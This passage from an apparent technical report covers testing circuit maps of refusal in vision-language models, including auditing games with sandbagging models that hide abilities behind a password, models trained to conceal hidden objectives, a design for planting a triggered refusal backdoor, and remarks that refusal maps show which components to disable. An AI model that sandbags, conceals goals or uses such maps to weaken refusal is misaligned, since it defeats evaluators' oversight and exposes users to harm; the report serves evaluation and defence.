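The natural choice among several circuits is the one with the highest faithfulness. In October 2026, Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* whether this picks the better circuit. They used four tasks in pretrained text models and ten small models with known circuits from the InterpBench benchmark. Their faithfulness score compares the circuit's output probabilities with the full model's on 100 prompts. They then judged each circuit by how often it gave the same answer as the full model on 100 other prompts, with excluded connections carrying values from unrelated prompts. For one task, completing a range of years, they counted correct answers instead.

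Each of four discovery methods was run 30 times per task, with a fresh sample of 100 prompts each time. On the Mary-and-John task, every run of every method returned a different circuit, though all the circuits were the same size. The EAP-IG circuits still matched the full model's answers 98% of the time on average, compared with 99% for the published circuit.

Faithfulness then ranked many of these circuits wrongly. The table covers pairs found by the same method on the four tasks in pretrained models.

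| Discovery method | Pairs ranked wrongly, values from other prompts | Average loss | Pairs ranked wrongly, zeros | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points | 44.1% | 4.1 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points | 37.6% | 1.4 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points | 39.9% | 1.4 points |
| Learned edge mask | 13.2% | 2.0 points | 42.9% | 11.8 points |

The loss is how much less often the preferred circuit gave the right answer. It was small when scoring used values from other prompts, so many of these errors were between nearly equal circuits. Some disagreement is also unavoidable, because a circuit can match the probabilities closely and still get a close decision wrong. The comparison puts scoring with zeros at a slight disadvantage, since the reference measure uses values from other prompts. But errors can be large. In an experiment with deliberately altered circuits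 for completing a range of years, scoring with zeros misranked 53.4% of pairs, with an average loss of 25.5 points.

Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to the replaced values, which give the circuit inputs it would never receive in the full model. A worse circuit can score higher because it performs better on those inputs. To test this, they restored some of the full model's values outside the circuits for 100 misranked pairs. This corrected the ranking in 96 pairs, both on the prompts used to find the correction and on new ones. They made up to 50 attempts per pair to find a correction, which makes success easier, but in 60 pairs restoring about 5% of the groups of excluded connections was enough.

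### Benchmarks and guarantees

Researchers can detect some of these failures by testing a method on models whose circuits are already known. InterpBench provides such models, so a researcher can compare the circuit a method finds with the intended one. On one InterpBench task, Geng and colleagues found that EAP's circuits matched the full model's answers only 26% of the time, while EAP-IG's always did. MIB, a second benchmark, standardises how researchers score methods for locating circuits and variables. Good results on either benchmark show that a method works on the models tested, but neither includes a VLM, and InterpBench's models are much smaller and simpler than any a company would deploy.

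Anani and colleagues address the sensitivity to examples directly. Their method runs a discovery algorithm many times on random subsets of the examples and counts how often it selects each component. A component is in the circuit if its selection rate exceeds a threshold τ, and out if the rate at which the algorithm omits it exceeds τ. The method makes no decision about the rest. At a chosen level of statistical confidence, these decisions stay the same if someone adds, deletes or replaces up to r examples, where

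r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

and p is the chance of leaving out each example in a run. With τ and p both at 0.9, r is 4. For the 96 requests that changed from refusal to compliance in the invented case, each run would use about ten requests, and the guarantee would cover changes to any four of the 96. It would not cover rewording all of them.

In GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, the certified circuits also used up to 80% fewer edges at the same or higher accuracy. In image classifiers, they were up to 56% more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of pictures. A circuit for African crocodiles kept the neurons for teeth and left out a neuron for birds. Anani and colleagues did not test a VLM.

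Their guarantee doesn't mean the circuit is unique. If ACDC always tests A before B in the OR example, it will discard A and keep B on every subset. The certificate would then place B in the circuit and A outside it, although either would work.

Hadad and colleagues use verification software to prove that the circuit's output stays within a fixed distance of the full model's for every input in a continuous region, such as all small changes to the pixels of a picture. A second proof covers every value the excluded components could take over such a region. In their experiments, tiny changes to the input broke the faithfulness of circuits found by sampling.

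A proof of this kind would help against attack images that rely on slight pixel changes, but it would not extend to a different picture. Such proofs have so far covered standard vision models from verification research, not VLMs, and scale is a serious obstacle. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu counted roughly 261,000 edges in part of Qwen2.5-7B. A single pass over them would need one proof per edge, and ensuring that every remaining edge is necessary could take up to 68 billion proofs. A quicker search needs only about 18 proofs, but it provides the weakest kind of minimality.

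### Checks for a refusal map

Someone mapping refusal in a VLM can test for instability and rival circuits without waiting for such proofs. Rerunning the search on resampled requests takes almost no extra compute with EAP-IG, because the method scores every edge separately for each request before averaging. In the invented case, the researcher can store the scores for the 96 requests, draw 100 new samples of 96 with replacement, and average the stored scores within each sample. The researcher can be more confident in an edge that appears in the circuit for 95 of the 100 samples than in one that appears for 55.

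The researcher should report how much these circuits overlap, alongside the overlap expected by chance. Overlap predicts little about behaviour, so the circuits also need to be tested on unseen variants. A circuit found with photographs can be tested on written words in images, on reworded requests and on new categories of harm. In each case, the researcher should compare its score with that of a circuit found on that variant, because a low score might only mean that the variant is hard to explain with any circuit of that size.

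A search can also find structure where there is none. In an experiment from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, probes for the sentiment of film reviews did better than chance at every layer of BERT, an early text model, but they were not reliably better than probes on 100 copies of the network with random weights. To check a refusal circuit for this problem, the researcher can repeat the whole search 20 times, each time choosing at random which of a request's two runs to label as the attack. The real circuit should score higher than all 20 results.

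Looking for a rival circuit takes more work. Removing the first circuit and searching the rest of the model, as Li and colleagues did with neurons, finds only rivals that share no units with the first. If both circuits depend on the same late direction, removing it disables the rival too. A researcher using a learned mask can avoid this problem by adding a third term to the SafeSeek objective, μ × (units shared with the first circuit). Raising μ pushes the search towards a different circuit but still lets it keep a part that every circuit needs. Rai and colleagues cite a 2026 study that found several circuits with little overlap for the same task, so this search could well succeed.

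If a different circuit does pass the same tests, the attack can help to distinguish the two. The researcher runs the restore test on each circuit, leaving out the parts they share. If this recovers 26 of the 48 lost points for the first circuit and 3 for the second, the first is a much better account of what the attack changed, even though both can produce refusals. If each recovers most of the points, the attack has probably suppressed two routes to refusal, and a repair could work through either.

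## Demonstrating the map to a customer

Suppose the supplier of the VLM in the invented case has mapped 50 neurons and wants to show a customer that the attack images defeat refusal partly by changing those neurons' activity. The customer can't read a circuit diagram and has no reason to take the supplier's word. The demonstration has to produce results that would have been different if the map were wrong.

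### Why diagrams and live ablations prove little

A circuit diagram represents a hypothesis. The supplier's staff chose which nodes to keep, how to group them and what to call them, and a diagram of the wrong circuit would look just as convincing. A heat map shows which parts of a picture a component uses, but the component may have no influence on the answer.

A live intervention looks more like an experiment, but the supplier can easily pick an example that works. In the invented case, restoring 50 random neurons raised refusals under attack from 80 to 88 of 200 requests, so at least eight requests went from a harmful answer to a refusal. The supplier could restore the random neurons in front of the customer on one of those requests, and the customer would see the same change as if the supplier had restored the neurons in a correct map.

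### The procedure

1. **Agree on the claim in writing.** "These neurons control safety" can't fail a test. A usable claim would be: "In this version of the model, restoring the 50 listed neurons to their blank-image values raises refusal under attack by at least 15 percentage points, and by more than any of 19 matched random sets does." The document also defines a refusal, names the judge that labels the answers and lists the kinds of attack that the claim covers.

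2. **Fix the model and the access to it.** Both sides record a fingerprint (a cryptographic hash) of the weight files, along with the numerical precision, the system message, the image preprocessing and the settings for generating answers. They also agree on who can run interventions. The customer rarely needs the weights, but somebody other than the supplier does.

3. **Let the customer hold back requests and attack images.** The supplier must not see them before the run. They should include whole categories of harm and pictures from sources that the supplier didn't use. The single visual neuron that Li and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-VL passed a test on held-out pictures from familiar sources and failed on new ones.

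4. **Record predictions before the run.** The supplier writes down the expected refusal rate for each condition and gives the third party a sealed copy of the map, so that nobody can adjust either afterwards. Predictions about kinds of request are harder to get right by luck. For example, the supplier might predict that restoring the neurons will bring back refusals for photographs but not for written words. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, judge explanations of a model's behaviour by a similar standard, which is whether they help someone predict how the behaviour changes when the prompt changes.

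5. **Run the mapped intervention beside the random ones.** With a blank-image condition, an attack condition, one mapped set and 19 random sets, 200 requests produce 4,400 answers. The operator gives each condition a code so that the judge doesn't know which answers came from the mapped neurons. The customer then reads a sample of the answers, including answers to harmless requests.

6. **Have a third party repeat it.** The third party starts from the weights and the sealed map, writes its own intervention code and relabels the answers. If it only reran the supplier's program, it would reproduce any faulty hook along with the result.

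### How precise 200 requests are

In the invented case, restoring the mapped neurons raises refusal under attack from 40% to 66%. If the two rates came from separate samples of 200 requests, the 95% interval for the rise would extend on each side by

1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 / 200 + 0.66 × 0.34 / 200) = 0.094

The rise is therefore 26 points, give or take about 9.

But the two samples are the same 200 requests, and a paired analysis makes use of that. Let b be the number of requests that changed from a harmful answer to a refusal, and c the number that changed the other way. The interval then extends on each side by

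1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Refusals rose by 52, so b − c is 52. If b is 56 and c is 4, the margin of error is 0.067, and the interval runs from about 19 to 33 points. The whole interval is above the 15-point minimum in the written claim. With only 50 requests and the same rates, the interval would run from about 13 to 39 points, and the supplier would not have shown a rise of at least 15 points.

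The mediated share is less certain. It is the fraction of the attack's effect that restoring the neurons undoes. Suppose the attack turns 96 refusals into harmful answers, restoring the neurons brings back 52 of those refusals, and no request moves the other way. The share is 52/96, or 54%, with an interval of about 10 points either side. The true share could be 44%, so the customer can't conclude that the neurons account for most of the attack's effect.

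Two common mistakes make results look more precise than they are. The first is breaking the results down too far. If the 200 requests cover ten categories of harm, each category has only 20, and a rise of 26 points within one category would be uncertain by about 21 points. The second is reusing a few images. If the customer supplies 20 attack images and uses each for ten requests, and outcomes for the same image have a correlation of 0.1, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The 200 requests give about as much information as 105 independent ones, and the paired interval widens from 7 to about 9 points either side. Adding new images therefore improves precision more than adding new requests for the same images.

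### Auditing games

The procedure tests one map, but a customer may also want to know whether the supplier's method can find a mechanism that someone else already knows. Researchers test this with auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and another group tries to discover it.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran such a game with a text model they had trained to pursue an objective and conceal it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the objective. Four teams are too few to tell how much access to internals matters, and the game included no harmless models, so it could not test whether teams would raise false alarms.

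*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a blue team could identify models that were sandbagging, or hiding an ability during a test. A red team trained five copies of a 70-billion-parameter text model. Two deliberately did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were decoys with harmless oddities, such as using too many double negatives. The blue team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers. To win, it had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to every sandbagger and at most 50% to every decoy, and a referee had to rate its evidence as sufficiently clear.

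The blue team classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three decoys of sandbagging. Probes of the models' activations correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger, but the decoys' oddities also triggered them, and the team found the scores hard to interpret. In a second phase of 80 person-hours, the team could train the models, and it classified two of the five correctly. In this game, access to internals produced better evidence than chat, but the evidence was still unreliable. One blue team and five models are too few to estimate a general success rate.

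Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, which allowed many more trials. They gave each of 56 copies of a text model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and trained the copies not to confess. The investigator could name ten candidate behaviours and succeeded if one was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool uses a second model to write many passages for the target to continue, and it needs no access to the target's internals.

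Tools that use a model's internals helped on only some of the models. On copies that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had milder training against confessing, five such tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On copies with the stronger training, they lowered it by about 4 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that investigators could fail to use the right clue even when a tool produced it. In one case, learned features pointed to programming tests, which were central to the hidden behaviour, but the investigator kept asking general questions about coding. A customer given a list of feature names would face the same difficulty.

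*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, October 2026) audited 163 copies of Llama-3.1-8B with planted medical biases. Access to the model's internals helped more with some biases than others. All three tools tested helped the investigator find a bias about race, but for a bias about age, pushing the model's activations towards honesty lowered the investigator's average score by 0.21 on a five-point scale. Chatting with the model worked best on copies whose written reasoning openly mentioned the bias.

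### Planting a mechanism in the customer's model

These games test whether an auditor can name a behaviour. A component map has to show which parts of the model produce the behaviour, so a blind test of the map needs a mechanism whose location someone already knows. The following design adapts the games to test a map this way.

The third party makes six copies of the supplier's model. In three of them, it trains a small chosen set of weights, such as those of a few attention heads, until the model refuses harmless questions whenever the picture has a certain coloured border. An unnecessary refusal is safer to plant than a failure to refuse, because nobody has to create a less safe model. The other three copies are decoys with oddities unrelated to refusal. The supplier must identify which copies have the planted behaviour, what triggers it and which components produce it. If the supplier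 knows that three copies have it, a random guess has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the right three.

To score the components, the third party restores the original weights of the parts the supplier named and checks that the unnecessary refusals stop. Restoring random parts should not stop them. The planted behaviour also relies on later components that nobody changed, so the third party shouldn't mark the supplier down for listing some of these.

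The supplier owns the original model and could find the changed weights by subtracting it from each copy. The third party therefore has to either make small, irrelevant changes throughout all six copies or have people who don't have the original do the search.

The copy must also behave like a normal model. Wang and colleagues propose three requirements. The planted behaviour should appear reliably with its trigger and rarely without it. The copy should keep its knowledge and ability to hold a conversation. Its answers and activations on unrelated inputs should look like the original's. Many published copies fall short. One set of models trained to give one-word decisions had lost so much ability that an example model gave no reasons when asked to explain a decision.

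Wang and colleagues got better results by training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers and then moving the weights part of the way back:

W = (1 − q) × W_original + q × W_trained

In one copy with the age bias, a q of 0.8 kept the planted behaviour at full strength and recovered some of the lost abilities. At 0.6 and below, the behaviour became too weak.

Passing such a test is still limited evidence that the real map is correct. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and Fornasiere (2026) built 61 models with seven training techniques and found that the technique strongly affected how easily interpretability tools could uncover the planted behaviour. Behaviours planted through more realistic training were often harder to uncover. A supplier that can't find a planted mechanism has a poor method, but finding it may only mean that it was easy to find. Because the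 planted copies test the method, the customer still needs the restore test on the original model.

### What the customer should accept

The thresholds in this table suit the invented case, and the two sides should set their own before the run.

| Claim | Evidence | Reason to reject it |
|---|---|---|
| The attack images weaken refusal | Refusal rates with blank and attack images on held-back requests | A blank or ordinary image causes most of the drop |
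| Refusal depends on the mapped components | Full answers after ablating them and 19 matched random sets | A random set does as much, or the answers are warnings or nonsense |
| The attack works partly through them | Refusal under attack after restoring their blank-image values | The paired interval for the rise includes values below 15 points, or a random set does as well |
| They account for most of the attack's effect | The mediated share with its interval | The interval includes 50% |
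| The map covers new attacks | The same test on the customer's images from new sources | The mediated share on new images is less than half its earlier value |
| The supplier's method can find a mechanism | Three planted copies among six | The supplier misses a planted copy, accuses a decoy or names parts that don't matter |
| The result applies to the product | Matching fingerprints and settings | The deployed model has been updated or compressed |

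The invented case passes the test in the third row if no random set performs as well. It fails the test in the fourth row because its interval runs from 44% to 64%.

The written conclusion should go no further than the rows that passed. A weak conclusion could read:

> Ablating the 50 listed neurons made this version of the model refuse fewer harmful requests than ablating any of 19 matched random sets did. We have not tested whether image attacks work through these neurons.

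A stronger one reports the restore test:

> On 200 requests that the supplier had not seen, the attack images lowered the refusal rate from 88% to 40%. Restoring the 50 neurons raised it by 26 points, to 66% (95% interval for the rise, 19 to 33 points). No random set of neurons raised it as much. About half of this attack's effect depends on these neurons, and we have not found what the rest depends on.

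The strongest wording needs much more evidence than the invented case provides:

> Restoring the listed components undid at least 80% of the drop in refusal for each of three kinds of image attack, one of which was new to the supplier. An independent laboratory obtained the same result with its own code. A search for a second circuit found none that passed the same tests. The supplier's method identified all three planted copies and flagged none of the decoys. These results apply only to the tested version and these three kinds of attack.

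None of these conclusions means that the model is safe. A model can have a well-mapped refusal mechanism and still comply with 60% of harmful requests under attack.

### When a map expires

Companies often compress a model before deploying it, by pruning (setting some weights to zero) or quantisation (storing weights with fewer bits). *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (Elluru, Singh and colleagues, March 2026) measures how compression affects a model's components and its refusals.

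For the component comparison, they compressed the encoders and connectors of two VLMs, ranked the parts by importance for questions about colour and size, and compared the rankings with those of the uncompressed models. The 25 most important parts mostly stayed the same, with overlaps of 0.72 to 0.80, where 1 means identical sets. The 25 least important parts overlapped less, at about 0.5 after pruning half of the weights and below 0.2 after 4-bit quantisation. Since these were ordinary visual questions, the figures may not hold for refusal. But if the refusal of harmful pictures relies on many weak contributions, as Li and colleagues' search suggests, a change among minor components could affect it.

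Elluru and colleagues measured refusal in LLaVA-v1.6-13B on 420 harmful inputs, each paired with a harmless counterpart. A judge separated refusals that made sense from incoherent answers.

| Version | Coherent refusals | Incoherent answers | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.0% | 0.0% | 61.0% |
| 30% of weights pruned | 31.7% | 3.8% | 64.4% |
| 50% of weights pruned | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.1% |
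| 4-bit quantisation | 33.9% | 1.9% | 64.2% |

Pruning half the weights cut genuine refusals by almost half. Harmful answers also became slightly rarer, because the model wrote nonsense more often. A customer who counted only harmful answers would have thought the pruned model was a little safer.

The same study includes a component list that would fail the second row of the acceptance table. Elluru and colleagues used activation patching to pick 30 of the model's 81 large components as critical for safety. When they pruned half of the weights in those 30, the model gave coherent refusals to 32.5% of the harmful inputs. Pruning ten random sets of 30 in the same way gave an average of 32.6%. The connector had the highest patching score, yet pruning it alone left the refusal rate at 35.8%. Pruning removes the less useful weights first, so it is milder than ablation and may leave a component's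 main function intact. Even so, these patching scores did not help identify the components whose loss would most reduce refusals.

A map should expire whenever the supplier changes the weights, the precision, the system message or the image preprocessing. The supplier can then rerun the restore test with the old map, the random sets and new requests. If the results still meet the agreed thresholds, the supplier can renew the map without a new search. Otherwise, it has to search for the components again.

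### When only an API is available

A customer who can only send prompts can measure refusal under all the image conditions of the invented case, and can edit one feature of an input at a time to see what changes the outcome. If the API returns token scores, the customer can also compute the refusal margin. These tests do not show which components are responsible for the behaviour. A map of an open model is a poor substitute for a map of the hosted one, because the same image can make a hosted model stricter and an open one more permissive.

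Karvonen and colleagues have automated such experiments for text. In one case, Gemma-3-27B wrongly described the range of a function with parameters called "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 answers. After the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made this error in one of 30. The explanation that the names misled the model is useful to a programmer, and finding it required no access to the model's internals.

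Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether reading the model's activations helps to predict the results of such edits. An AI predictor saw the original conversation and a proposed edit, with or without one of three tools that describe activations in words or as named features. None of the tools improved its predictions, although the same kinds of tool had helped in games with planted behaviours. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour but almost never stated that one caused the other. This suggests that a customer would learn little about causes from reading descriptions of what a model's features respond to. The result doesn't count against the restore test, because the study excluded tools that change activations.

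A supplier that won't release its weights can instead host several versions of the model behind coded addresses: one with no intervention, one with the mapped neurons restored, and the rest with random neurons restored. The customer sends the held-back requests to all of them. But the customer can't see what the server does, so a supplier could add an ordinary safety filter to the "restored" version to produce a large rise in refusals. Harmless requests would expose a crude filter, but only an inspector with access to the server can rule out a more sophisticated one.

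### How much to disclose

A list of the components that support refusal also shows which ones to disable to weaken it. The risk is greatest for models with public weights, because anyone with the list can disable those components. Someone who can only send prompts to a hosted model can't disable a neuron directly, but knowing which images suppress it could help them design an attack.

Keeping a map secret gives limited protection. Researchers have published the search methods, and Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that erasing one direction largely ends refusal in many open text models. Withholding a map of an open model mainly stops attackers who lack the skill or computing power to repeat the search. Disclosure has a clear benefit, because outsiders can inspect the map and find errors.

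The two aims conflict less if different people receive different information. The customer needs the claim, the refusal rates, the random controls and the intervals, but not the neuron numbers. The third party needs the full map and should work under a confidentiality agreement. Published reports can describe the method and the kind and number of components without giving their locations, as Li and colleagues did. The held-back attack images also need protection, because they work and because a supplier that keeps them can train on them before the next test.

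### Cost and value compared with red-teaming

Behavioural red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make a model misbehave, is a cheaper way to answer the customer's first question than a component map. Karvonen and colleagues put the API fees for one automated investigation, with 5 to 15 experiments, at $1 to $2. A thousand such investigations would cost less than the labour for one serious audit. Taylor and colleagues' blue team spent 240 person-hours on five models. A component map needs a search, the demonstration's 4,400 answers, an independent repetition and staff who can carry out interventions correctly.

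Red-teaming also has limits. If 200 attacks of one kind all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.5%, and the supplier learns little about attacks that nobody tried. A map could help if several attacks work by changing the same components, because the supplier can then monitor or repair those components and test whether new attacks of the same kind also fail. The benefit isn't assured, since editing the wrong components sometimes improves refusal almost as much as editing the right ones.

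A customer who only has to decide whether to buy should pay for red-teaming first. A map is worth its cost when a decision depends on the cause of the model's behaviour, for example when the supplier claims that a fix removes the underlying fault and will work on images nobody has tested.

### What official rules require

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the most detailed official text on this subject. It is part of a voluntary code of practice that providers of the most advanced general-purpose models can follow to meet their duties under the EU AI Act. It assumes that only about 5 to 15 companies will fall under these duties.

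The code's appendix on model evaluations requires providers to run valid, reproducible tests and to check safeguards under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking. Evaluation teams receive access to activations, gradients and raw output scores "as appropriate", and the appendix gives 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations. Providers must also bring in independent external evaluators, with some exceptions. They must not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without permission, a term that would also be sensible for a private demonstration. The appendix doesn't require a component map, and a provider could meet it with behavioural tests alone.

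The European Commission can also evaluate models itself. *Article 92* of the EU AI Act requires it to adopt detailed rules for these evaluations, and its AI Office may first question a provider about internal testing and safeguards. The Commission issued draft rules on 12 March 2026. Uuk (2026) explains in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* that the draft would give the Commission access to model weights, hosting infrastructure and the state of the running system, and that the Commission could also make providers switch off logging that would let them track the evaluation. Uuk supports these powers and works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter oversight.

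Uuk's criticism of the draft's test of independence also applies when a customer chooses a third party. The draft mainly considers ownership, staff and contracts over the previous 12 months. Uuk points out that this omits research funding, free computing time and seats on advisory boards, and he wants evaluators to declare such interests for the past three years.

Some companies also write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A map that passes the restore test could support one narrow claim in such an argument, for example that a repair acts on the components an attack changes. The claim that harmful answers are rare enough would still need behavioural evidence from the deployed system.

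The draft gives access powers to the Commission, not to customers. A buyer who wants the restore test, the planted copies or a repeat after each update has to negotiate for them in the purchase contract.
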